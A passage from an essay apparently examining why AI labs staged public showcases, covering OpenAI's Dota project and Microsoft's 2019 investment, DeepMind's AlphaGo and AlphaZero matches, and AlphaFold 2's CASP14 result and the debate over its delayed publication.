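Altman then proposed a smaller deal in which OpenAI would work with Xbox, Microsoft's video game business, and share its technology in exchange for more sponsorship of the Dota research. The Xbox team was interested, but not enough to cover the $35 million to $50 million in Azure credits that OpenAI wanted. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI instead bought compute for the Dota project from Google, the company its founders most feared would win the race.

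Nadella reopened the question in January 2018, when he heard that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was highly skeptical. He did not think Microsoft had gained much marketing benefit from the collaboration so far, and he complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

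Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough. He wrote that Altman was "all about gaming and beating human champions perhaps motivated by DeepMind". Shum was guessing, and his colleague Eric Horvitz suspected that the point was to show why people should worry about AI. But Shum's guess fits Victor's account of why Brockman wanted a win. A lab trying to keep up with DeepMind might choose a contest against human champions because AlphaGo had made such contests famous, whether or not any funder wanted another.

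OpenAI's growing reputation gave it some bargaining power. Scott wrote that it was building credibility among AI researchers very fast, and he worried that it would leave for Amazon and speak badly of Microsoft as it left. Zander feared that it would then produce a major innovation for a competitor. These worries made Microsoft reluctant to let OpenAI go, but they did not persuade Scott or Zander to pay for the Dota project.

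### Why Microsoft invested in 2019

The capped-profit company that OpenAI created in March 2019 allowed it to offer backers a return, which a charity could not do. Altman later testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money for safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). In July 2019, three months after OG lost, Microsoft invested $1 billion. It received the exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, a commercial license to OpenAI's technology, and an option to invest another $1 billion.

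The available evidence suggests that something other than Dota changed Microsoft's mind. In June 2019, Scott emailed Nadella and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, as a good explanation of why he wanted the deal.

Nadella said in a deposition that he and Scott had found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than other approaches. Gates would have preferred Microsoft to build its own AI. Hood expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling Azure services than from its capped return on the investment.

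None of the executives gives the Dota matches as a reason in these documents. The record is incomplete, since Musk's side chose the exhibits to support its case, and the executives may have discussed the OG match elsewhere. But when Nadella explained his reasons under oath, he pointed to a different line of research. If an OpenAI showcase helped persuade him, it was more likely the 2019 announcement of GPT-2 than Dota.

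### A pitch to funders or an experiment?

OpenAI (2025) stated in a court filing that its Dota project had shown that more compute, combined with a general learning algorithm, improved performance "seemingly without limit". By its account, the founders concluded that progress toward AGI would require billions of dollars of compute a year. On this reading, OpenAI ran the project as an experiment and sought money because of what it learned.

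This account is convenient for a company that had to justify turning to investors, but emails from the time support much of it. In his June 12 update, two months before the Dendi match, Sutskever told Musk that 95 percent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. He wrote that a lab could now link hundreds of GPUs to run an experiment 100 times larger than one machine could handle, in about the same time, so to stay competitive a lab needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before.

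Sutskever expected the full Dota game to need experiments at least ten times the size of the current ones, and he wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months. Musk answered that they should find the cheapest way to ensure compute was not a constraint. In his July memo, Sutskever also cited recent work at Google and Facebook, so Dota was probably one of several things that convinced him.

In April 2018, Zilis told Musk she had heard from Altman that the five-player program was doing better than expected. Its sharp improvement was apparently making people at OpenAI worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought.

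But this explains only why OpenAI trained a Dota program, not why it put the program on stage. It could have learned how performance rose with compute from private games against paid testers, as it was already doing in July 2017. It could also have tested the program's strength against a professional without an audience, so it must have had another reason to want people watching.

The best evidence that this reason was partly money is a private journal entry Brockman wrote on November 6, 2017, which appears in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). He was deciding what to tell Musk about staying a nonprofit, and he wanted to see what the "fundraising landscape" looked like first. His hypothesis was "after robot hand and 5v5, totally diff world." He expected that OpenAI could raise money far more easily once it had shown a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube and a program winning at five-player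 Dota. He was writing for himself, so he had little reason to misstate what he hoped these results would do.

Brockman wrote the entry three months after the Dendi match, so it does not show that he was thinking about funders when he chose Dota. He estimated that OpenAI would need no more than $150 million in 2018 and said more money would not make the lab move faster at that point. He was thinking about the billions it would need later. Musk told him that nobody would give that much and that potential backers would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion figure.

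The order of events offers only limited support for Brockman's hypothesis.

| Date | Showcase | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | | Microsoft offers $60 million of compute for $10 million |
| August 2017 | Program beats Dendi | Altman asks Microsoft for about $300 million more in compute; for-profit talks with Musk begin |
| September 2017 | | The talks fail and Musk says he will stop funding OpenAI |
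| January 2018 | | Microsoft executives again argue against a bigger deal |
| August 2018 | OpenAI Five wins an exhibition, then loses at The International | |
| December 2018 | | Altman is working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft |
| March 2019 | | OpenAI announces its capped-profit company |
| April 2019 | OpenAI Five beats OG | |
| July 2019 | | Microsoft invests $1 billion |
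| October 2019 | Robot hand solves a Rubik's Cube | |

Microsoft gave OpenAI a large discount before the first Dota match and turned down a request from it soon afterward. The two companies were already negotiating again months before OpenAI beat the Dota team OG, and at that time Altman thought OpenAI had enough money for about two years. Microsoft invested its billion dollars before the robot hand, one of Brockman's two showcases, solved the cube, and Nadella attributed the decision to language models rather than to Dota, the other showcase.

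The Dendi match may have done more to help OpenAI with other backers. In January 2018, Musk congratulated the founders on a successful fundraising round. Later that month, Brockman told him that reputable people were willing to donate and had a "very large appetite" for investing. Brockman credited this to his and Sutskever's ability to convince such people that AGI might arrive within ten years. The recent public victory must have made that easier to believe, though Brockman did not say so.

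Gabe Newell, the co-founder of Valve, gave OpenAI more than $20 million and in 2018 was the only member of its "informal advisory board", according to PC Gamer. Valve owned Dota 2 and ran The International, so OpenAI must have dealt with his company to appear there. Newell's donation is the most likely case of the Dota program bringing in money, but the project could have won him over through private dealings with Valve as easily as through the match.

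## The case that games were tests of general intelligence: AlphaGo and its successors

DeepMind's leaders gave a scientific reason for taking on champions. They wanted to build programs that could learn almost anything, and they considered games the best way to measure their progress. DeepMind had belonged to Google since 2014, so it did not need a match to impress outside investors.

### Why DeepMind used games

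A game has a clear score, so researchers do not have to argue about how well a program did. The best human players have practiced for most of their lives, so they set a high standard. A program can also play against itself as many times as its owner's computing budget allows. Medicine lacks these advantages, since doctors disagree about diagnoses, treatments can take years to show results, and patient records are scarce and private.

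In the conversation that McDowell reported, Hassabis called games "the perfect proving ground" for algorithmic ideas. In O'Reilly's *Chapter 8. DEMIS HASSABIS*, an interview from a book about AI researchers, he described games as "just our training domain". He added that DeepMind was doing this work to build general algorithms for real-world problems, not just to solve games.

Playing in public makes the test harder to dispute. A lab that experiments in private can keep trying until it wins and report only that attempt. If it announces the opponent, rules and date beforehand, the public will also hear about a defeat.

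But a program can win at a game without anything like general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and chess programs kept improving for the next two decades. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that these programs relied on chess knowledge supplied by human experts, so adapting them to other problems took a lot of work. AlphaGo's victories therefore support DeepMind's argument only if the program learned in a more general way.

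### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. The board allows more arrangements than there are atoms in the universe, so no computer can check them all. Chess programs had handled a smaller version of this problem with rules for judging a position, such as how much each piece is worth. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist could find rules that worked for Go, so programs had to learn to judge positions.

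AlphaGo used two neural networks. One proposed moves by giving each legal move in a position a probability. It first learned from records of human games which moves strong players tended to choose, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The other network estimated how likely a player was to win from a given position, which it learned from the results of self-play games.

A search combined the two networks. Starting from the current board, it tried a promising move, then a promising reply, and continued until it reached a position it had not yet examined. The second network evaluated that position. AlphaGo also played a quick, rough game from there to the end, and the search blended the two results into a score for every move that had led there. In later rounds, it explored high-scoring moves more often, but also tried some less-explored ones in case the first network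 had underrated them. After many thousands of rounds, AlphaGo played the move it had explored most.

Little of this depended on Go in particular. Someone applying the method to another game would need its rules, records of good play and a lot of compute, but would not have to work out a strategy.

### From Fan Hui to Ke Jie

DeepMind first tested AlphaGo against a professional in October 2015, in a private match with Fan Hui, the best player in Europe. AlphaGo won five games to none, Inverse reported. No program had beaten a professional in the full game without a handicap before. DeepMind kept the result quiet for more than three months, until Nature published its paper on January 27, 2016.

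This left doubt about how AlphaGo would fare against the best players in Asia, who were much stronger than Fan. Google DeepMind (2016) included several forecasts in the press release for AlphaGo's next match, against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. Yoo Changhyuk, who coached the Korean national team, thought Lee would win easily if AlphaGo had not improved since October. Ke Jie, a leading Chinese player, also expected Lee to win. DeepMind apparently put AlphaGo's chances at 50 percent, judging by a question its staff expected from journalists.

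Lee, who had won 18 world titles, played AlphaGo in five games at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul between March 9 and 15, for a $1 million prize. Each side had two hours per game, followed by three one-minute countdown periods. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) reported the results as they came in. AlphaGo clinched the match by winning the first three games, then lost the fourth and won the fifth after 280 moves. DeepMind gave the prize money to UNICEF, science education charities and Go organizations.

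Two moves became famous. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised the expert commentators. According to a post on Google's blog, DeepMind calculated that the chance of a human playing it was 1 in 10,000. Since AlphaGo had started by learning from human games, this was good evidence that it had gone beyond copying them. In the fourth game, Lee played an equally unlikely move, move 78. AlphaGo responded with a mistake and lost. DeepMind would probably have learned less about this weakness from another opponent like Fan.

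The size of the audience is uncertain. Google reported that tens of millions of people in China watched live streams of the match. *The Concept of 'Cat Face'* (Taylor, 2016), published in the London Review of Books that August, gave tens of millions for live online viewing in general. A figure of 200 million viewers also circulates, but in Google's post that number refers to page views of a hashtag on the Chinese social network Weibo. One person can account for many page views, and some people who viewed the hashtag may never have watched a game.

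In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, three games to none in Wuzhen, China. DeepMind then retired it from competition.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo's reliance on human games weakened the argument that its method was general, because many problems have no human experts to learn from. In October 2017 DeepMind published a paper on AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned Go entirely through self-play. Two months later, Silver and colleagues applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in a program called AlphaZero.

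AlphaZero has a single network that both proposes moves and predicts the result. It plays a game against itself, searching ahead before every move. After the game, the training process adjusts the network to reduce the following error, which it adds up over many positions:

(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**

Here *z* is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and *v* is the result the network predicted, so the first part shrinks as its predictions improve. The list **p** contains the probabilities the network gave to the possible moves, and **π** lists how much the search explored each one. The second part is smallest when the two lists match. The full formula also has a term that keeps the network's internal numbers from growing too large.

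This works because the search looks ahead, so it usually chooses better moves than the network would on its own. As the network learns to match the search, it suggests better moves without searching. The next search starts from those suggestions and can find still better moves.

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero in 100-game matches against leading programs.

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses |
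|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60, 0, 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training and Elmo at shogi after less than two. After eight hours, it was better at Go than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. It examined far fewer positions than its opponents, about 80,000 a second in chess compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to the most promising moves.

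These results are much better evidence of generality than the match in Seoul. Go suits this kind of network unusually well because Go's rules are the same everywhere on the board and a position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value. In chess and shogi, different pieces move in different ways, and some can cross the whole board in one move. A method that worked only because of Go's symmetry would probably have failed at these games. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that general methods could also produce strong play.

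However, AlphaZero was general only in a limited sense. The researchers trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy that mastered chess could not play Go. All three games also have exact rules and no hidden information, which allowed the program to practice millions of times in simulation. Few scientific problems are like this. The short training times are also a little misleading, since DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips just to generate the practice games.

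DeepMind's best-known contribution to science, AlphaFold, learned mainly from protein structures that biologists had already measured, not from self-play. The games may have given DeepMind confidence and experience that helped with AlphaFold, but AlphaFold did not simply reuse AlphaGo's method. DeepMind was fairly modest about AlphaGo's generality in 2016, writing on Google's blog after the Lee match that it was "still a long way" from a machine that could flexibly do the full range of human intellectual tasks.

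### What the tests did not require

DeepMind tested AlphaZero in matches between programs, without an audience, and published the results in a paper. The results impressed Brockman and Musk, who both mentioned AlphaZero in their emails. DeepMind evidently didn't need a live event to earn scientific credit or alarm its rivals.

DeepMind could also test a program against top players quietly. Around New Year 2017, an improved version of AlphaGo anonymously played 60 fast online games against leading professionals and won them all. DeepMind revealed the player's identity only as the series ended. Sixty games give a better idea of a program's strength than five, although fast games are easier for a computer.

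The best scientific argument for a live match is that DeepMind could not hide a loss. Viewers saw AlphaGo go wrong in the fourth game. But DeepMind could have achieved most of this transparency without television coverage in several countries, by announcing a match in advance, hiring a neutral referee and publishing the moves.

DeepMind also didn't need to choose Lee. It needed somebody much stronger than Fan, and Ke Jie had said that he and "all the active Chinese pros" wanted to play AlphaGo. Lee was a national hero in South Korea, where a television channel broadcasts Go. In the press release, Park Chimoon, vice chairman of the country's Go organization, the Korea Baduk Association, hoped that Lee would "prove humans' remarkable intelligence". This made the match a contest between humanity and machines, which helped to attract viewers but was irrelevant to measuring how well AlphaGo played.

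Lee's recollection suggests how much the publicity changed the event. Lee (2024) wrote in *8 years later*, a post for Google's blog, that when the company invited him, he thought the match was "a casual experiment" that he would win easily. He realized how big it was only when it became public.

The planning notes attached to the press release show how much effort went into promotion. The staff scheduled press conferences after every game, collected comments from Korean professors, Go players and a singer, and wanted "fun stats/facts" about Go for Western journalists, who would know little about it. They also prepared for the question of whether Google would be the real winner even if AlphaGo lost, because the match would strengthen its position in AI. A film crew also followed the team for the documentary *AlphaGo*, released in 2017. Neither the film nor the $1 million prize made the test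 more accurate, though a professional might reasonably expect payment for risking his reputation.

### Getting there before Facebook

DeepMind also had a rival in Facebook. *Go at Facebook* (Kierulf, 2015) reported that by November 2015, Facebook's researchers had a program that played at the level of a good amateur on a popular Go server. By then, Hassabis had hinted that DeepMind had a surprise coming. A month later, Yuandong Tian, who worked on Facebook's program, told Wired that the two companies had a "friendly rivalry" and that whichever solved Go first would take pride in it.

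About twelve hours before DeepMind announced its victory over Fan, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that researchers had spent two decades on computer Go and added, "We're getting close." The British Go Association's *Mark Zuckerberg (of Facebook natch) posts about Go* reproduces his post, which linked to a paper by Facebook researchers. *No Go*, a Guardian column by HAL 90210 (2016), identified that paper as an update of the one from November. The update described a program that had come third in a competition against other programs.

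Zuckerberg may have been trying to get ahead of DeepMind's announcement. Business Insider's *Google's British AI startup beat Facebook in the race* (2016) reported that Facebook might have heard about the announcement and rushed out the update, which contained several typos. An anonymous source said that people on Facebook's AI team had heard rumors of DeepMind's result, and believed that Zuckerberg knew too. The evidence is thin, but the timing would otherwise be quite a coincidence. If he hoped to share the attention, it didn't work. DeepMind was on the cover of Nature, and more than 200 media outlets reported its result.

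Facebook was well behind, since its program could beat only amateurs, and its November paper had already given a good idea of the program's level. But DeepMind could not be sure how quickly Facebook would improve, or what other companies were doing in secret.

A wish to beat Facebook would suggest that DeepMind wanted more than a test, because AlphaGo would have been just as good a test of general learning if Facebook had beaten a champion a month earlier. DeepMind would only have lost the credit for being first. But that wish would not mean that Hassabis's scientific reasons were insincere. Researchers in every field want prestige and rush to publish before their competitors, because the first to make a discovery gets nearly all the recognition.

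### What fame bought DeepMind inside Google

A famous result could also help DeepMind get resources from its owner, Google. The LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography notes that Hassabis had chosen Google over other buyers mainly because it credibly promised enough compute. He still had to make sure Google kept this promise as its priorities changed. The biography describes considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive since 2015. To the reviewer, Pichai sounded a bit shortsighted about AI's potential. Google's founders understood it better, but were no longer active enough in the company to make up for this.

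In that situation, AlphaGo's fame must have helped DeepMind, because Google would have been embarrassed to cut the budget of a lab that had just become known around the world. Google also got good advertising for its cloud computing business when it revealed in May 2016 that AlphaGo had used its new AI chips, called TPUs, against Lee.

DeepMind's resources grew after the match. Its staff and related costs nearly quadrupled between 2016 and 2018, and by the end of 2017 it could use 5,000 TPUs for AlphaZero. For years DeepMind did not have to contribute to Google's profits, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to AlphaGo, because Google was spending more on AI in general and had offered DeepMind generous support from the beginning.

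DeepMind also wanted more say over its own future, partly for safety reasons. Its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman was the leader most eager to make Google agree to an ethics and safety board, according to the *Book review*. The lab spent years negotiating for greater legal independence. Its fame should have given it a strong bargaining position, since its researchers could threaten to leave and Google would lose a source of prestige. But Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting that independence. If Hassabis had hoped that famous victories would give him control over how Google used AGI, they did not give him enough.

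A leader who feared careless development might plausibly have sought prestige to influence a powerful company. But no public DeepMind document comparable to Brockman's journal records what Hassabis expected the Lee match to achieve within Google.

### Science or prestige?

The scientific explanation accounts well for DeepMind's choice of problem and for what it did next. After beating Lee and Ke, DeepMind trained a version without human games, then tried the same method on chess and shogi, as researchers would if they wanted to know how general it was. A company that only wanted attention could have stopped after the two matches. The sequence of programs is also consistent with what Hassabis told James Manyika in a dialogue published as Hassabis and Manyika, that a deep desire to understand the world had always driven him.

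Prestige better explains how DeepMind presented AlphaGo, including the choice of a national hero as its opponent, the prize and the film. DeepMind also kept AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui secret until Nature was ready to publish, which shows that it felt no general duty to report its progress immediately and was willing to wait when that led to a bigger announcement.

Hassabis's personality makes the two hard to separate. The *Book review* describes him as someone who sees himself as a pure scientist and wants to surpass Newton and Einstein, which is an ambition for both knowledge and standing. Mallaby also recounts that Hinton told Bostrom he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway, Hinton admitted that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Hinton was not involved in staging AlphaGo's matches, but his answer shows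 that a scientist can fear a technology and still want very much to help invent it.

### What Hassabis has since said about racing

Hassabis spoke about competition more openly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Five months later he told Mallaby, "This is wartime," and complained that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". In an interview with Cleo Abram for Huge Conversations, he said everyone was locked into a "ferocious commercial pressure race" and that rivalry between the United States and China added to the pressure. He would have preferred to keep AI in the lab for longer and use it for scientific breakthroughs.

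At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Hassabis warned that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep it safe, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). He said rules would work only if most nations agreed to them, which seemed "very difficult for the world to do". In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities. Hassabis supported the general direction of this proposal, according to Avi Blizovsky's *האם צריך להאט את מרוץ הבינה המלאכותית?* (2026), published on the Israeli science site Hayadan.

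In these remarks Hassabis mostly attributed the race to commercial and political pressure. Yet in June 2026, ten years after AlphaGo, he told McDowell's audience that it was "maybe the start of the modern AI era". If he is right, AlphaGo, his most famous showcase, probably helped draw in some of the competitors he now worries about.

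## The case that showcases proved AI's benefits: AlphaFold at CASP14

On the night of March 13, 2016, with one game of the Seoul match left to play, a film crew followed Hassabis as he walked through the city with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team. "I'm telling you, we can solve protein folding," Hassabis said, as Kahn (2020) reports in *Know when to fold 'em*. Mallaby's biography also describes the walk, which a review in The Wire cited as a sign of Hassabis's restlessness. His interest in protein folding predated DeepMind. In 2009 he had come across Foldit, an online game in which people with no training in biology compete to fold proteins.

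AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for this problem, is the best example for those who think the labs staged showcases to prove that AI would help people. If DeepMind's plan to solve intelligence went wrong, people who had no say in it would suffer too, so DeepMind arguably owed them some evidence that success would benefit them. A scientific result could provide that evidence in a way that a win at Go could not. AlphaFold also avoided the theme of machines beating humans, which Microsoft's marketing staff had disliked in the Dota project.

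### Why the shape of a protein matters

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which a cell joins in an order set by a gene. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in the folded protein.

Biologists can read the order of a protein's amino acids cheaply, but measuring its shape is slow and expensive. In the most common method, they grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and work out the shape from how the rays scatter. Kahn cites an estimate of about 12 months and $120,000 per protein. By 2020, biologists knew the sequences of about 180 million proteins but had measured the shapes of only about 170,000, according to *AlphaFold* (2020), DeepMind's announcement of its result.

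The chemist Christian Anfinsen argued in his 1972 Nobel Prize speech that, in theory, a protein's amino acid sequence alone should be enough to work out its shape. But a typical protein could fold in an estimated 10³⁰⁰ ways, too many for a computer to try.

Many species have evolved slightly different versions of the same protein, and comparing them gives clues to its shape. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one requires a matching change in the other. The first AlphaFold, from 2018, used a neural network to estimate the distance between every pair of amino acids. A conventional program then looked for a shape that fit these distances.

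AlphaFold 2 used one network for the whole process of predicting a protein's shape. The network took in the protein's sequence and related sequences from other species, and repeatedly revised its estimate of which amino acids were close together. It then converted this estimate into positions in space and refined them. DeepMind trained all these steps together, so every part of the network learned to reduce the error in the final shape. AlphaFold 2 also rated how reliable each part of its prediction was, so biologists could tell which parts to trust.

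### A blind test with an outside judge

Early claims in protein structure prediction were often wrong. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that some researchers may have "predicted" shapes they already knew. In 1994 the biologists John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis started CASP to prevent this.

Every two years, CASP's organizers collect about 100 proteins whose shapes other scientists have just measured, or are still measuring, but have not published. They give competing teams only the proteins' sequences, and the teams have a few weeks to submit predicted shapes. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured shapes without knowing which team made each prediction.

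The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. A computer lays the predicted shape over the measured one as closely as it can. It then finds what percentage of the amino acids are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms of their correct positions, and averages the four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

An angstrom is a tenth of a nanometer, roughly the width of an atom. If a prediction places 60 percent of the amino acids within 1 angstrom, 80 percent within 2, 90 percent within 4 and all of them within 8, it scores 82.5. A score of about 20 is no better than random, and a score of about 50 means the overall shape is right. Moult considers a score of about 90 competitive with laboratory measurements, but Lupas and colleagues put the threshold at 95.

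*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) gives the median scores below. The leads come from John Jumper, who headed the AlphaFold team, as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020). The hardest proteins are those that do not resemble any protein of known shape.

| Contest | Best entrant | Median, all proteins | Median, hardest proteins | Lead over next team on hardest proteins |
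|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASP12, 2016 | An academic group | – | about 40 | – |
| CASP13, 2018 | AlphaFold | 68.5 | 58.9 | about 6 points |
| CASP14, 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | 92.4 | 87.0 | 25 points |

AlphaFold's win in 2018 was clear but not overwhelming, since it made the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins. Two years later, AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for 88 of 97 proteins, as AlQuraishi (2020) noted in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*. It scored above 90 on about two-thirds of them and below 70 on only five.

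The results were so good that the assessors suspected foul play. One said that the team, which the assessors knew only as group 427, either was close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow". Andrei Lupas, another assessor, proposed an extra test. His laboratory had X-ray data on a microbial protein but had failed for almost ten years to work out its shape, so nobody could have leaked the answer. With AlphaFold 2's prediction as a guide, his team found the shape in half an hour.

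The blinding was imperfect. Lupas told Nature that he and most others had guessed group 427's identity (Scientific American republished the article as *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*). But a computer calculates the GDT score, so their guesses could hardly have affected it. Because CASP has outside judges, it is still better evidence than a match that DeepMind organized itself.

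### A big announcement without a method

DeepMind and CASP announced the result on November 30, 2020. Journalists had attended a press conference the week before. DeepMind had also given Kahn interviews for a long feature, which came out on the day of the announcement. DeepMind also released a video about the team. Dynamically Typed, an AI newsletter, described glowing coverage in Nature and The New York Times and praise from leaders of rival labs, including Sutskever at OpenAI.

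In its headline, DeepMind called AlphaFold "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology". CASP's judges largely agreed. *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (CASP, 2020) also used the word "solution", although it quoted an organizer who said the problem was "largely solved for single proteins". Most proteins work in groups, which AlphaFold 2 could not yet handle well. Bouatta and colleagues added that predicting a protein's final shape does not explain how it folds.

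Scientists complained more about what DeepMind left out. It gave a brief talk at the CASP conference on December 1 and promised a paper, but released no code and set no date for giving others access. AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who had worked on the same problem for years, wrote that the talk "barely resembled a methods talk". In 2018, DeepMind had explained enough for many groups to reproduce its results right away. AlQuraishi warned that holding back details could "poison the well of goodwill". He admitted that DeepMind had just beaten him to some of his own ideas, but he also defended its claim to have solved the problem, so his complaint was probably not just resentment.

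In *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*, a Nature article republished by Portside, David Baker described "doom and gloom" among academics. His University of Washington group had come second. He asked how anyone could keep working on a problem if someone else had solved it but would not say how. His colleague Minkyung Baek said she felt as if she had lost her job.

Baek, Baker and their colleagues then built their own version from the ideas in DeepMind's talk. They described the program, RoseTTAFold, in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021). It processes the sequence, the distances between amino acids and their positions in space simultaneously, passing information among the three. It came close to matching AlphaFold 2 and easily beat every other CASP14 entrant. In June 2021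 the team opened a free website where anyone could submit a sequence. Within about a month, some 500 people had used it to predict the structures of more than 5,000 proteins. UW Medicine's press release, *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, pointedly contrasted the team's release with DeepMind's delay.

On July 15, 2021, DeepMind published its AlphaFold 2 paper in Nature and released the code, which companies could use too. RoseTTAFold's paper came out in Science the same day. A week later, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of about 350,000 predicted structures, including those of almost every human protein. In July 2022, they expanded it to more than 200 million structures, covering nearly all the proteins known to science.

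DeepMind may not have published because of RoseTTAFold, despite the matching dates. It had promised a paper from the start, and seven and a half months is not long for a major journal article. But it could have posted a draft online earlier, as AlQuraishi had urged. DeepMind announced the result before it was ready to explain it, so it got the publicity in November while its competitors had to guess at the method.

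DeepMind's announcement did not give safety as a reason for withholding its methods, though a lab that feared a race might withhold them for that reason. The secrecy did not hold competitors back for long, because Baker's group needed only a rough outline and the knowledge that the approach worked. AlQuraishi thought this knowledge mattered a great deal, since before AlphaFold 2 nobody could be sure that a solution was within reach. A showcase can therefore help rivals even if the lab publishes no code.

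### Why AlphaFold was less likely to feed a dangerous race

In protein prediction, helping rivals was mostly good. After DeepMind's first win in 2018, many academic groups adopted similar methods. By 2020, about half of the CASP teams mentioned deep learning in their summaries, and Microsoft and the Chinese company Tencent had entered. On proteins of medium difficulty, the best scores from teams other than DeepMind rose 10 points in two years, to 75. DeepMind's showcase made the field more competitive, and biologists got better tools as a result.

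AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins. A competitor who copied it would have a useful scientific instrument but would not be much closer to AGI. A careless winner also would not cause the kind of disaster that Armstrong and colleagues modeled, since a careless team in CASP would usually just make bad predictions.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for a few weeks on hardware roughly equal to 100 to 200 GPUs, which it called "relatively modest", so the project also did not show rivals that they needed enormous computers. OpenAI's Dota project had suggested that more compute would keep improving results, a much more worrying lesson for anyone who feared a race.

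The free database is also harder to criticize than a victory at Go. Any number of laboratories can use the same prediction, and the predictions are useful even to people who distrust DeepMind. But AlphaFold's success still had human losers. Small academic groups had led the field for decades, and AlQuraishi wrote that DeepMind's result had "blown to pieces" the field's core.

### How much good it has done

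Biologists started to benefit before the announcement. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, DeepMind published predictions for several little-studied proteins of the coronavirus, and laboratory work later confirmed its prediction for one of them, ORF3a. DeepMind also planned to study sleeping sickness and other tropical diseases, and worked with the nonprofit Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative. These diseases mostly affect poor people, so a company interested only in profit would be unlikely to choose them.

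In 2024 Hassabis and Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker, who won for designing new proteins. As of February 2025, researchers could download predictions for the complete protein sets of 48 organisms, according to the review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

These figures measure how widely the predictions are available, not how many patients they have helped. In 2020, AlQuraishi doubted that AlphaFold would change drug discovery in the short term, because most of the cost comes later, when companies test whether a drug works in the body. *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It*, a 2024 article reposted by Fudan University, reported that AlphaFold 2 had not replaced experiments and had made the need for them clearer. Such tools still could not simulate how proteins change over time or behave inside cells. The scientist Paul Adams said AlphaFold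 "changed everything and nothing". DeepMind had proved that AI could be very useful to biologists, but the promised medical benefits were much less certain.

### Was benefit the reason?

AlQuraishi suspected that DeepMind chose its biggest projects partly for the attention. He wrote that it "cares about making a splash" and had promoted Go, StarCraft and AlphaFold with "massive media blitzes". He also noticed that it preferred problems with a clear score, and CASP publishes a ranking every two years. Pushmeet Kohli, who ran DeepMind's science division, however, told Kahn that DeepMind looked for "root node" problems, whose solutions open up many other areas of research. Protein folding fits both descriptions, so DeepMind's decision to work on it does not show which reason mattered more.

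DeepMind's work in hospitals is a more revealing case because it was useful but brought little prestige. Its DeepMind Health division helped build an app to identify patients at risk of kidney injury. The work became controversial when reporters revealed that a hospital partner had broken data protection law by giving DeepMind access to patients' records. In 2019 the division moved to Google, which DeepMind said would let it stay true to its research roots. If DeepMind's main aim had been to prove AI's benefits, it would have had a strong reason to continue the hospital work, although the scandal had made that much less attractive.

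AlphaFold also advertised DeepMind to researchers. AlQuraishi thought the lab's real value to Google was basic research that attracted the best people in machine learning. Jumper is an example, but he did not need a showcase. He applied after hearing a rumor that DeepMind was interested in proteins.

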